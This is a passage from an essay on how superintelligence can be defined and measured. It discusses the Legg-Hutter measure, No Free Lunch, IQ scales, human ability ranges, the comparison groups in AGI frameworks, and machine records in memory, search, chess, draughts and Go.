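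The theorem helps much less with the Legg-Hutter score, because complexity appears in the exponent. A difference of $c$ bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by $2^c$. In the table, $c = 2$ is enough to reverse the order, and $c = 100$ could change the weights by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a new reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

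Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's score can depend on the reference machine when the machines are badly chosen. If AIXI is built on one reference machine, a second machine can put 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Measured with the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. All deterministic agents would then score close to 0 or close to 1, so the continuum of scores disappears as well.

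They also constructed machines that make AIXI itself act badly. With such a machine, AIXI assigns a high probability to a world in which any departure from some fixed policy brings zero reward forever. It then follows the policy for as long as it expects even a modest reward from it, so it never collects the evidence that would show this belief is false. If the policy is bad enough, this version of AIXI scores close to the minimum on the original scale. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

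Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, which seems fair, but they offer no natural alternative. An earlier attempt to find one looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from a trusted machine, but someone still has to choose the trusted machine. Hutter invented AIXI, yet he and Leike conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence. The choice of machine determines how the score weights tasks, so the old argument about weighting remains but is harder to see.

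Dominance solved the problem of weights for an ordinary list of tasks, but it can't do so for all computable environments, because no agent dominates another over the whole set. Leike and Hutter prove this by considering the first situation in which two agents choose different actions. A simple environment can lead both agents to that situation, then reward the supposedly inferior agent forever for its choice and give the other nothing.

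Legg and Hutter give an example of such an environment. A questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes without hesitation, but this time the questioner shoots the player. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. This outcome wouldn't show that the survivor was more intelligent, or that superintelligence is impossible because a machine would also have been shot. But no system could meet a definition that requires superiority in every possible environment, so "domains of interest" is an essential part of Bostrom's definition.

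### No Free Lunch

The same difficulty lies behind the No Free Lunch theorems, which critics of general intelligence often cite. In the basic version, all learning or search algorithms have the same average performance on new inputs across all possible functions from one finite set to another, with each function weighted equally.

For example, suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, which makes eight possible functions. A learner sees that the first two outputs are both 1 and has to predict the third. Two of the eight functions fit, and they give different third outputs, so either prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) works through the case of seven yes-or-no inputs, where there are 128 combinations and about $3\times10^{38}$ functions. Averaged over all these functions, even the best method is wrong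 half the time on combinations it hasn't seen, the same as guessing.

The conclusion depends on the equal weights. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that if every history of the sky's colour is equally likely, then after 1,000 years of blue the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) says that equal weighting puts nearly all the weight on functions that look almost random, whereas weights like Legg and Hutter's concentrate on functions with some structure. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that for a finite set of equally weighted functions, the tie holds if and only if shuffling the outputs of any function in the set always produces another function in the set. Shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps produces random noise,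 so a set of realistic maps fails this condition, and Igel and Toussaint think that most practical classes of problem do too.

These objections don't justify dismissing the theorem. Wolpert (2020), one of its originators, says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he never meant to recommend giving all problems equal weight. He argues that an algorithm does well only to the extent that it fits the problems it meets, and that showing that real-world problems have unequal weights doesn't identify which algorithm fits them. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems has to lose by as much on the rest. Wolpert also objects that people who try to refute the theorem with algorithmic information theory, the field from which Kolmogorov complexity comes, simply assume a different set of weights.

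That objection also applies to Legg and Hutter, since their preference for simple environments is an assumption about which problems matter. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the assumption is weak, because it requires only that the world have some structure and doesn't specify which kind. This seems reasonable, at least for a definition meant to apply to our world, since without that assumption we would have no grounds for expecting people to learn anything either.

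### The dispute over human generality

Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that true generality isn't feasible, and that this undermines definitions such as Legg and Hutter's. They also argue that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each.

Neither argument quite succeeds. No Free Lunch rules out an algorithm that is best at every problem, but Legg and Hutter never required one, and AIXI is claimed only to have the best weighted average. If all problems are weighted equally, specialists and generalists tie, so the theorem doesn't favour specialists either. The argument from resources assumes that a system has to prepare for each task separately and in advance, but a system could instead learn a task when it comes up, and what it learns may help with other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure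 can help, though they warn that tasks can also interfere with one another during training. Their claim that a specialist can often beat a generalist with the same resources is stronger, but it repeats Kelly's point about trade-offs, and a superintelligence has to beat people, not specialist machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that humans aren't general, which Hassabis and Musk reject. In December 2025, Hassabis accused Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk endorsed the criticism. Hassabis is describing a brain with unlimited time and memory, like a Turing machine, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues mean people as they are.

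These two positions are compatible. Suppose someone has to memorise a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 40 yes-or-no inputs, and the answers follow no pattern. There are about 1.1 trillion answers, which would take roughly 35,000 years to memorise at one per second. Hassabis is right that a brain with unlimited memory and time could do this, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no actual person could. A computer could store the answers in about 137 gigabytes. But with 100 inputs there would be about $10^{30}$ answers, more than any existing computer could hold, so machines can also perform only a small fraction of possible tasks.

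Generality in Hassabis's sense can't rank minds, because even a cheap laptop would have it if given unlimited memory and time. The sense that Goldfeder and colleagues prefer is more useful for comparison, but nothing is general by that standard.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to "exceed humans at any task humans can do", and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, and they reject measuring progress specifically against people. Measuring learning rather than present skill is useful because a tester can observe how a system handles a few unfamiliar tasks instead of testing an ever-longer list of skills.

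But the definition still uses a human standard. Its first half refers to humans without specifying which ones or by how much the system must exceed them. Its second half depends on utility, which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, both of which come from people.

It's hard to see how the definition of SAI could have left people out. No Free Lunch applies to learning algorithms, so a system that adapts to tasks is no more exempt from the theorem than one that already performs them. SAI is feasible because its scope is limited to what humans can do and what has utility, and both limits are human ones. The definition also sets no deadline, so a system that needed a thousand years to overtake people at each task would satisfy it, though it would do very badly on the proposed measure of speed.

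### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues consider their proposal closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet. In the passage they quote from his *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, taking account of a system's priors (what it knows before it starts to learn), its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If two systems start with similar knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, but one has practised for ten hours and the other for ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

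The Legg-Hutter score rewards fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way, but it doesn't penalise an agent for starting with the answers. The table of AIXI's moves would score almost as high as AIXI, whereas by Chollet's standard it would hardly be intelligent, because its creator supplied all its answers. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

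Chollet's notion of efficiency also differs from the speed that Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. Suppose a person needs 100 one-hour games to reach a certain standard, while a machine that starts with comparable knowledge needs 100,000 games but plays them 10,000 times faster. The machine learns faster, because it reaches the standard in 10 hours and the person takes 100. But the person is more efficient by Chollet's definition, because the machine needed a thousand times as much experience.

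If the machine goes on to beat every human player, it is superhuman at the game, however we judge its learning. A machine that outperformed humans this way in every field could meet Bostrom's 2014 definition while learning less efficiently than a child. How much that matters depends on the work. In a simulated game, the machine can make up for its inefficiency by practising quickly. In medicine or politics, where experience accumulates slowly and some mistakes are irreversible, it may never get practice equivalent to 100,000 games.

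## Measured differences among people, and which people to compare with

Some object that human ability varies too widely to define a level above it. To judge this objection, we would need to know how far apart people are in ability, and we can't learn that from the best-known measure of intelligence.

### What an IQ score can show

An IQ score shows how someone ranks. The publishers of a test give it to a large sample of people, rank their marks, and convert each rank into a point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average, which means that someone did better than about 98% of the sample, not that they are 30% more intelligent than the average person.

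For the same reason, "twice as intelligent" means nothing on this scale. The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are only conventions, and changing them changes the ratio between two people's scores. If scores followed the bell curve all the way up, the top person among eight billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, with an IQ of about 195, nearly twice the average. With an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 1,130, about two and a quarter times the average. With an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 15, the same person would score about 9% above the average.

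Ranks also have an upper limit. According to the encyclopaedia article *IQ classification*, most tests report no score above 160, a rank of about one in 30,000, and a quarter of people would get a score 10 points different on another test. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could produce people with an IQ of about 1,000. As a rank, that would mean the cleverest person in about $10^{784}$, far more people than could ever take a test, so the number would be meaningless for a person or a machine.

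In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose a scale that spreads out the top ranks. They sort test questions by the abilities involved and give each question a level equal to $-\log_B p$, where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and $B$ is a base fitted to the data. If $B$ is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they take results from school and reasoning tests and use a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done, allowing for age, schooling, language and health. The best version of the method made only small errors when it predicted a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the estimates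 are right for people who weren't tested.

These levels still measure rarity. One person in 100 can answer a level-2 question and one in 10,000 can answer a level-4 question, but the level-4 question doesn't necessarily take twice as much ability. With a base of 10 and eight billion people, the scale ends just below level 10, where only one person in the world succeeds. Questions that nobody can answer would separate a superintelligence from the best people, but they have no level on this scale.

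### How widely people differ

Some performances are measured in units that allow ratios, such as seconds, metres and published papers. In *The Range of Human Capacities*, the psychologist Wechsler (1935) compared people on many such measures. A 1936 review with the same title counts some ninety major studies in the book, with samples from about 200 people to nearly 100,000. The studies cover bodily traits such as height, pulse and brain weight, and abilities such as tapping, card sorting and memory span. For each trait, Wechsler compared a person near the top of a thousand people with one near the bottom. People usually cite the book for its finding that the ratio between them is often only about two or three to one.

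This suggests that people are all rather alike, but the method has limits. It ignores roughly the top thousandth of the population, about eight million people today, who include many of the specialists that a superintelligence would have to beat. Many of the traits are also physical, and the review lists IQ among the abilities. In 1935 an IQ was usually a child's mental age as a percentage of their actual age, so dividing one IQ by another made some arithmetical sense, which it doesn't for modern scores. Wechsler started from the literal meaning of "capacity" as volume, such as the amount of air a person's lungs can hold. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, rejects Wechsler's conclusion about intelligence. Six litres of air are twice as much as three, but nobody has found an equivalent unit for intelligence.

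Measures of achievement can show much larger differences among people. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, the physicist Shockley (1957) counted scientific publications and found that some researchers produced at least fifty times as many as others. He noted that people differ much less in simpler acts, such as running a mile or speaking quickly.

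Shockley explained the difference by treating scientific output as the product of several largely independent factors. Zener (1970) fitted Shockley's data with three, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. If the factors multiply, someone with 3.7 times as much of each will produce about fifty times as much. With four factors, a ratio of 2.7 in each would be enough, which is within Wechsler's range, so Shockley's and Wechsler's findings can both be right. *Leaky Pipelines* describes the resulting distribution as log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of people's outputs form a bell curve. A scientist can then be vastly more productive than most colleagues without being many standard deviations above them in any single talent.

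Zener concedes that Shockley's samples were too small to tell a log-normal distribution from a Pareto distribution. A Pareto distribution has more extreme cases at the top, so the choice between them affects estimates of how far ahead the best people are. The ratio of best to worst is infinite in a typical distribution that Zener (1968) shows, because more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years. Papers also vary in quality, and publishing many of them takes time, money and colleagues as well as ability.

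AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions a session of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. The ratio between those scores is again infinite, but it depends on how hard the organisers made the problems. If they had added ten easy problems worth ten points each, and everyone had solved them, the same people would have scored 100 and 200, a ratio of two to one. AI Impacts also repeats a claim that programmers differ tenfold in productivity, but notes that this is disputed, so it is weak evidence.

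### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse at the low end, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" and Einstein almost next to each other. He argues that human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, and that evolution took far longer to get from mice to people than to produce the differences among people. If he is right, an AI system could go from ordinary human ability to genius almost at once.

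When Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right. In the discussion of this on the blog Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon said the diagram might show either how much design effort it takes to build a mind or what the mind can accomplish. She thought that the gap in design effort between chimpanzees and people was obviously much larger than the gap between one person and another, but that this was less obvious for accomplishment.

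Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as his critics supposed. He replied that a sufficiently biased scale, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity, can make Einstein's lead as large as one likes. He also wanted to measure the ability behind the accomplishments, since two identical Einsteins would have very different results if one did physics and the other was locked in an asylum. This is a fair criticism of evidence like Shockley's, but an ability that we can't infer from results is hard to put on any scale.

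Even with agreed numbers, which of two gaps is larger can depend on how they are compared. Slate Star Codex gives figures for the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people by ratio (five times against three), but smaller by subtraction (2 against 5).

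AI Impacts sides with Hofstadter and finds the human range large relative to the space below it. On most tasks, people range from complete inability to world-champion level. Results such as Shockley's suggest that the best are many times better than the mediocre, and programs took decades to cross the human range in several games. AI Impacts doesn't claim to know how far the space extends above people. It also concedes that the differences in achievement might come from learning or non-cognitive skills.

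Yudkowsky's conclusion seems to follow from the similarity of human brains. If a tiny change turns a village idiot into Einstein, a programmer might find that change quickly. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks this inference is wrong. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Some are slow because their fuel tanks are broken. Mending a tank might take only an afternoon, because the work of designing a rocket car has already been done. Someone who has just built a first car that goes two miles per hour can't expect to be an afternoon away from a rocket car. In the same way, the cleverest people may be copies of the same design with fewer faults.

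Differences in intelligence among people may be weak evidence of how hard it would be to improve on the human brain. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will always differ in how many they carry, and the size of the resulting differences in intelligence will depend on how often the mutations arise, how much harm they do and how strongly selection favours intelligence. In that case, we would see much the same variation whether improving an undamaged brain was easy or nearly impossible. Grace allows that the variation would be informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

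This argument removes a reason for expecting machines to pass quickly through the human range, but it doesn't give a reason for expecting them to be slow, and it doesn't measure the range. Alexander complains that it doesn't address the main puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between that person and Einstein.

He tries several other ways to reconcile the two views. Perhaps most people use their brains very inefficiently for tasks such as chess, like a girl whose powerful computer can run only *Minecraft*, so that she has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. But brains are well suited to seeing and moving, and self-driving cars at the time still seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers. Alternatively, machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse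 at others, with an average that falls inside the human range, though he found it surprising that the average should land there so often. A commenter under the essay answered that people only hold contests between humans and computers in tasks where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like filling in a spreadsheet.

The explanation that Scott Alexander finds most complete, in Slate Star Codex, is that people may be so far beyond other animals that even damaged versions of the human design span an enormous range of ability. He imagines a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. As weak support, he cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That difference of 450 is not much smaller than the 550 between the smallest of these brains and a large chimpanzee's. He admits that the idea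 may be on the wrong track. The scale is invented and, as with IQ, nothing fixes the size of its units.

The dispute is relevant to defining superintelligence mainly because it affects how much the choice of human competitors matters. If the human range is narrow compared with the steps by which machines improve, a system that beats the median adult will soon beat the best expert, so it hardly matters which of them a definition mentions. If the range is wide, machines could beat the median adult decades before they beat the best expert.

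### The groups that researchers use

Researchers who define levels of AI capability compare systems with quite different groups of people. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which sets out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. For instance, it compares a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of such adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (originally called "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans, and ASI is a system that does so over a wide range of non-physical tasks.

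The group therefore changes with the task. It contains billions of people for writing a letter, but may contain only a few hundred for a specialised branch of mathematics. A general system at the "Competent" level would have to match the median surgeon's knowledge of surgery, the median translator's command of Finnish, and the skills of most other professions, which no single person does. Genewein and colleagues equate this level with their own median-human AGI, but the two standards differ wherever the median person lacks the skill. Most adults have never studied Finnish, so a system could easily translate it better than the median adult and still be much worse than the median translator.

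*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, uses one group of people for all its comparisons, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They take the same tests as the machine under the same conditions. The resulting profile shows what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

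They considered requiring a system to beat the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also depends on how many people take part. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. A developer could therefore make a machine "better than every human tested" by testing fewer people. The requirement in "Levels of AGI" that a system outperform 100% of humans doesn't depend on sample size, but the best human performer may be someone the testers never tested.

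Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare machines with a "well-educated adult". They test ten abilities drawn from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, give each a weight of 10%, and call a total of 100% AGI. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. These scores aren't percentiles, so 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 did better than 57% of people. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the dimensions tested, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. A machine might therefore equal many graduates and still fall short of AGI.

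Hendrycks and colleagues' scale is useful for finding weaknesses, such as the score of zero that both models received for storing new long-term memories. They recommend reporting the ten scores separately, because a system with 90% overall and no such memory would have a form of amnesia. But the scale can't measure superintelligence, because a system with full marks in mathematics, for example, can keep improving without scoring any higher. To define superintelligence, they use Bostrom's 2014 wording, in which the comparison group is just "humans".

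Genewein and colleagues use the largest comparison group, requiring an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. They define the collective's performance as the best that a large group could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. This definition answers Bostrom's 1998 complaint that organisations do worse than a single brain in many fields, because a collective that can give the task to its best member can't do worse than that member.

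### One score, several groups

Suppose a machine scores 1.5 standard deviations above the adult mean on a test. The table compares it with five groups, assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve. The figures for the groups are invented and are in units of the standard deviation of all adults.

| Group | Mean | Spread | Machine's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population, including children | −0.5 | 1.1 | 97th |
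| All adults | 0 | 1 | 93rd |
| Well-educated adults | +0.5 | 0.9 | 87th |
| Adults who have the skill | +1 | 0.8 | 73rd |
| Experts | +2 | 0.7 | 24th |

We find the percentile by subtracting the group's mean from the machine's score, dividing by the group's spread and looking up the result on the bell curve. For the experts this gives (1.5 − 2) ÷ 0.7, or about −0.71, which is the 24th percentile. The machine therefore beats 93% of adults but only 24% of experts. If "Levels of AGI" used all adults as its group, the machine would pass the 90th percentile and earn the label "Expert", even though most experts score higher. Morris and colleagues intend the comparison to be with adults who have the skill, and by that measure the machine is only "Competent".

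A machine that scored +5 would be above the 99.99th percentile of every group in the table, so we would not need to agree on which group to use, just as we did not need to agree on weights when one system led on every task. But this is only one test, and it compares the machine with individuals, whereas a team of experts could score higher than any of its members.

Whether someone counts as an expert depends partly on how they rank against other people. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky imagines a virus that kills so many people with high IQs that the whole curve shifts down by one standard deviation. He says the next generation would still have physicists, but they would be people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's. If this lowered the experts' mean from +2 to +1 without changing their spread, the unchanged machine would rise from the 24th percentile of experts to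 the 76th.

### A standard that moves

The human standard has tended to rise with schooling and better tools. A thousand years ago, the median adult couldn't write. If better tools raised the adult mean by half a standard deviation without changing the spread, a machine that had been 1.5 standard deviations above the mean would drop from the 93rd percentile to the 84th. AI can be one of those tools, so progress in AI may raise the standard people judge it by.

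The 2010 cut-off that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI avoids this problem, but nobody can run the comparison. It would take ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts who had forgotten everything their fields have learned since 2010. Testers would have to estimate how such a group would do, perhaps from problems that real research fields took a decade to solve. The same paper ties AGI to the median performance of "today's humans", so the lower threshold has no fixed date unless "today" means the year of publication.

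Whether to fix the standard depends on the question. A historian who wants to know when machines first became superintelligent needs a fixed threshold, or the date could keep getting later as people improved. For someone deciding whether to use a machine, the right comparison is people with their current tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which regulators would sensibly compare with a person driving a car with modern safety features, since that is what it would replace.

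The width of the human range and its changes over time don't rule out something above it, just as differences in people's height and weight don't stop a container ship from being larger than all of them. Variation is a much bigger problem for "human level" on its own, which refers to a point inside the range without saying which one, and the same problem applies to "AGI". A claim of superintelligence that names no group is also too vague to check, as the example of the machine at +1.5 shows. Once the group, its tools and the date are stated, the claim can be true or false however much the group's members differ.

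## Records of machines passing people in storage, search and games

Computers beat everyone at a few abilities, so for these abilities it hardly matters which people they are compared with. The usual examples are storage, search and board games, and some people conclude from them that superintelligence has already arrived, at least in part. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the machines do better.

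### Storage

*How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, gives the best-known measurement of how much an adult remembers, about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains the method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many questions were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. Often a second group who had never met the material took the same test, which showed how many answers people could guess. People retained about two bits for each second they spent memorising, whatever the material. At that rate, memorising for sixteen hours a day over seventy years would add up to about three billion bits, before any forgetting.

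Estimates from anatomy are far higher. The brain has somewhere between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and if each holds one bit, its capacity is between ten thousand and a million times Landauer's figure. The mathematician John von Neumann counted every nerve impulse in a lifetime and got $10^{20}$ bits, which Merkle thinks is almost certainly too high.

These estimates differ so much because they measure different things. Counting synapses suggests how much the tissue might hold, but the brain is highly redundant and many synapses may add nothing to its capacity. Landauer counted only what people could show in a test, so he missed skills such as riding a bicycle. He made this distinction in the title of his 1988 reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

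Counting bits also requires assumptions about how people encode what they remember. *One Minute Every Moment* gives the example of someone who can hold seven digits or seven letters in mind. With the most efficient code, the digits need about 23 bits and the letters 33, but people don't switch to a special code for digits, so the count can understate the memory they use. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an adult's knowledge of English takes 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of that is word meanings, assuming 40,000 words at 300 bits each. The paper's upper estimate is more than three times as high.

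A one-terabyte drive, an ordinary size for a laptop, holds eight trillion bits. That is 8,000 times Landauer's estimate but slightly less than the lowest estimate from synapses. Matching the highest would take 125 such drives. So a laptop can store far more than people have been shown to remember, though possibly less than a brain could hold.

Exact recall can be measured directly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite a memory champion who studied binary digits for five minutes and correctly recalled 1,467 of them. A drive that writes 100 megabytes a second saves that many in about two microseconds, but it can't do anything with them. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have much more hardware than the stored information needs. If he was right, comparing capacities leaves out this kind of retrieval, which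 is what human memory does best.

### Throughput

Zheng and Meister, biologists at Caltech, also estimate that people take in and use information at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits typists, since people take in information at a similar rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took in the cube's arrangement, about 65 bits of information, in 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second for simple choices to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 bits per second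 is best read as an order of magnitude. Estimates also depend on how information is counted. The survey lists speech at 39 bits per second, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) finds only 13 in conversation, after allowing for the listener's ability to predict words from context.

The New York Times (2024) compares a person's 10 bits per second with the 262 million bits per second that a typical American home can download. The download rate is 26 million times higher, but the two figures count different things. The download figure includes every bit the connection carries, whereas the human figure includes only the typist's choices that affect the text, not how hard each key is pressed. If a program wrote 100 words of English a second and we counted its output as Zheng and Meister count the typist's, it would produce about 500 bits per second, still fifty times the human rate.

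The main criticism, from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, is that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to unconscious control of the body, which they think carries most of a person's information (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including activities like walking could give much higher rates. Small differences in force are noise in typing but may be essential when someone crosses a slippery rock.

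Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mostly as a question of what the brain retains from its senses. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes absorb only about two bits of information about the angles of lines. This calculation doesn't measure how much information a cat uses when it lands on a narrow fence. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies on fixed tasks. Machines are therefore clearly ahead of deliberate human output, but nobody has shown that they are ahead of everything a nervous system does.

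### Two kinds of search

"Search" can mean retrieving stored information, as a web search does, or exploring possible moves or solutions to find a good one, as a chess program does when choosing a move.

Computers have long been far better than people at retrieval, because a good index lets them skip almost all the stored data. Exploration is harder because the possibilities multiply with each step. If every chess position offered 30 moves, looking four moves ahead would mean searching 810,000 positions, and looking eight ahead would mean searching about 656 billion. Doubling a computer's speed would let it search only about a fifth of a move further.

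A chess program needs a good way to decide which moves to ignore. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of a leading program and attributes 30–50% of a decade's progress to faster hardware and the rest to better programming. The games were quick, so the result may not hold for slower play.

Computers have worked out whole chess endings and stored the results, so a program can look up the right move instead of finding it again. The Independent mentions one such calculation, which proved that a king, rook and bishop can beat a king and two knights from any normal position, though the win may take at least 220 moves. That ending had not occurred in a century of grandmaster games.

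Recent work in mathematics also mixes retrieval with exploration. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), quotes a report that AI tools had helped to settle about 100 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in a few months. Mostly, the tools helped by finding relevant results in the existing literature, but in at least two cases a language model constructed an original proof with little human input. The figure of 100 doesn't show how many of the problems required any exploration.

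### Chess, Go and draughts

Games provide the longest records of machines catching up with people, and chess has a rating system that predicts results. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is $d$ points above an opponent's has an expected score per game of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. In a hundred games, the stronger player might then win 98 and draw two.

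AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human beginners at about 800 and the highest human rating, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, at 2882. A program was playing at beginner level by 1957. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall, since it was only one match. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 while the highest human rating of the time was 2851. (*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* prefers 2005 and a different program, Shredder 9.)

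Rybka's lead of 51 points gave it an expected score of only 0.57, so it was superhuman without greatly exceeding the best player. By July 2020, the top program was rated 3558, which was 676 points above Carlsen's record and gave it an expected score of 0.98. These figures assume that the computer and human lists use the same scale, which is uncertain because the listed programs mostly play one another. Elo still gives "greatly" a usable meaning within one game, which an IQ score can't do. AI Impacts knows of no upper limit to performance at chess.

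Draughts has a limit to how well it can be played. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the crossing from about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television, to 1994, when Chinook took the world title. Chinook and the champion, Marion Tinsley, had drawn all six games of their match when he withdrew with pancreatic cancer, so the program became champion without defeating him. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team "weakly" solved the game, finding a way for either side to guarantee a draw from the starting position.

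No machine, however intelligent, can beat a draughts player who never makes a mistake. Suppose a perfect program plays a hundred games against a superb human player, wins two and draws the rest. Its score is 0.51, which corresponds to a lead of about 7 Elo points. No program could lead that player by 800 points, because the player so rarely loses, even to perfect play. Programs could still get better at beating weaker opponents, since a weak solution of the game doesn't include the best reply to every mistake.

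*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 and better than all humans in 2017. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to settle who is stronger, so Grace relies on an October version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. By the Elo formula, this is a lead of about 363 points. The October version was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless he was at least that much stronger than the May version.

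This inference assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. That assumption can fail. People later beat Go programs rated far above any human by using an unusual strategy that the programs handle badly, even though it would not work well against a good human player. The ratings may still have been accurate, because a rating summarises results against the opponents a program has met, and few of them had played this way.

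The label "superhuman" is correct for these programs in ordinary games against strong players, but not when opponents may study a program beforehand to look for flaws. A person who lost to the same trick twice would probably start to watch for it, while a program that doesn't learn between games can keep losing to it. Such a flaw does little harm in a Go program, but a system that guards a bank's accounts will face people who are looking for one.

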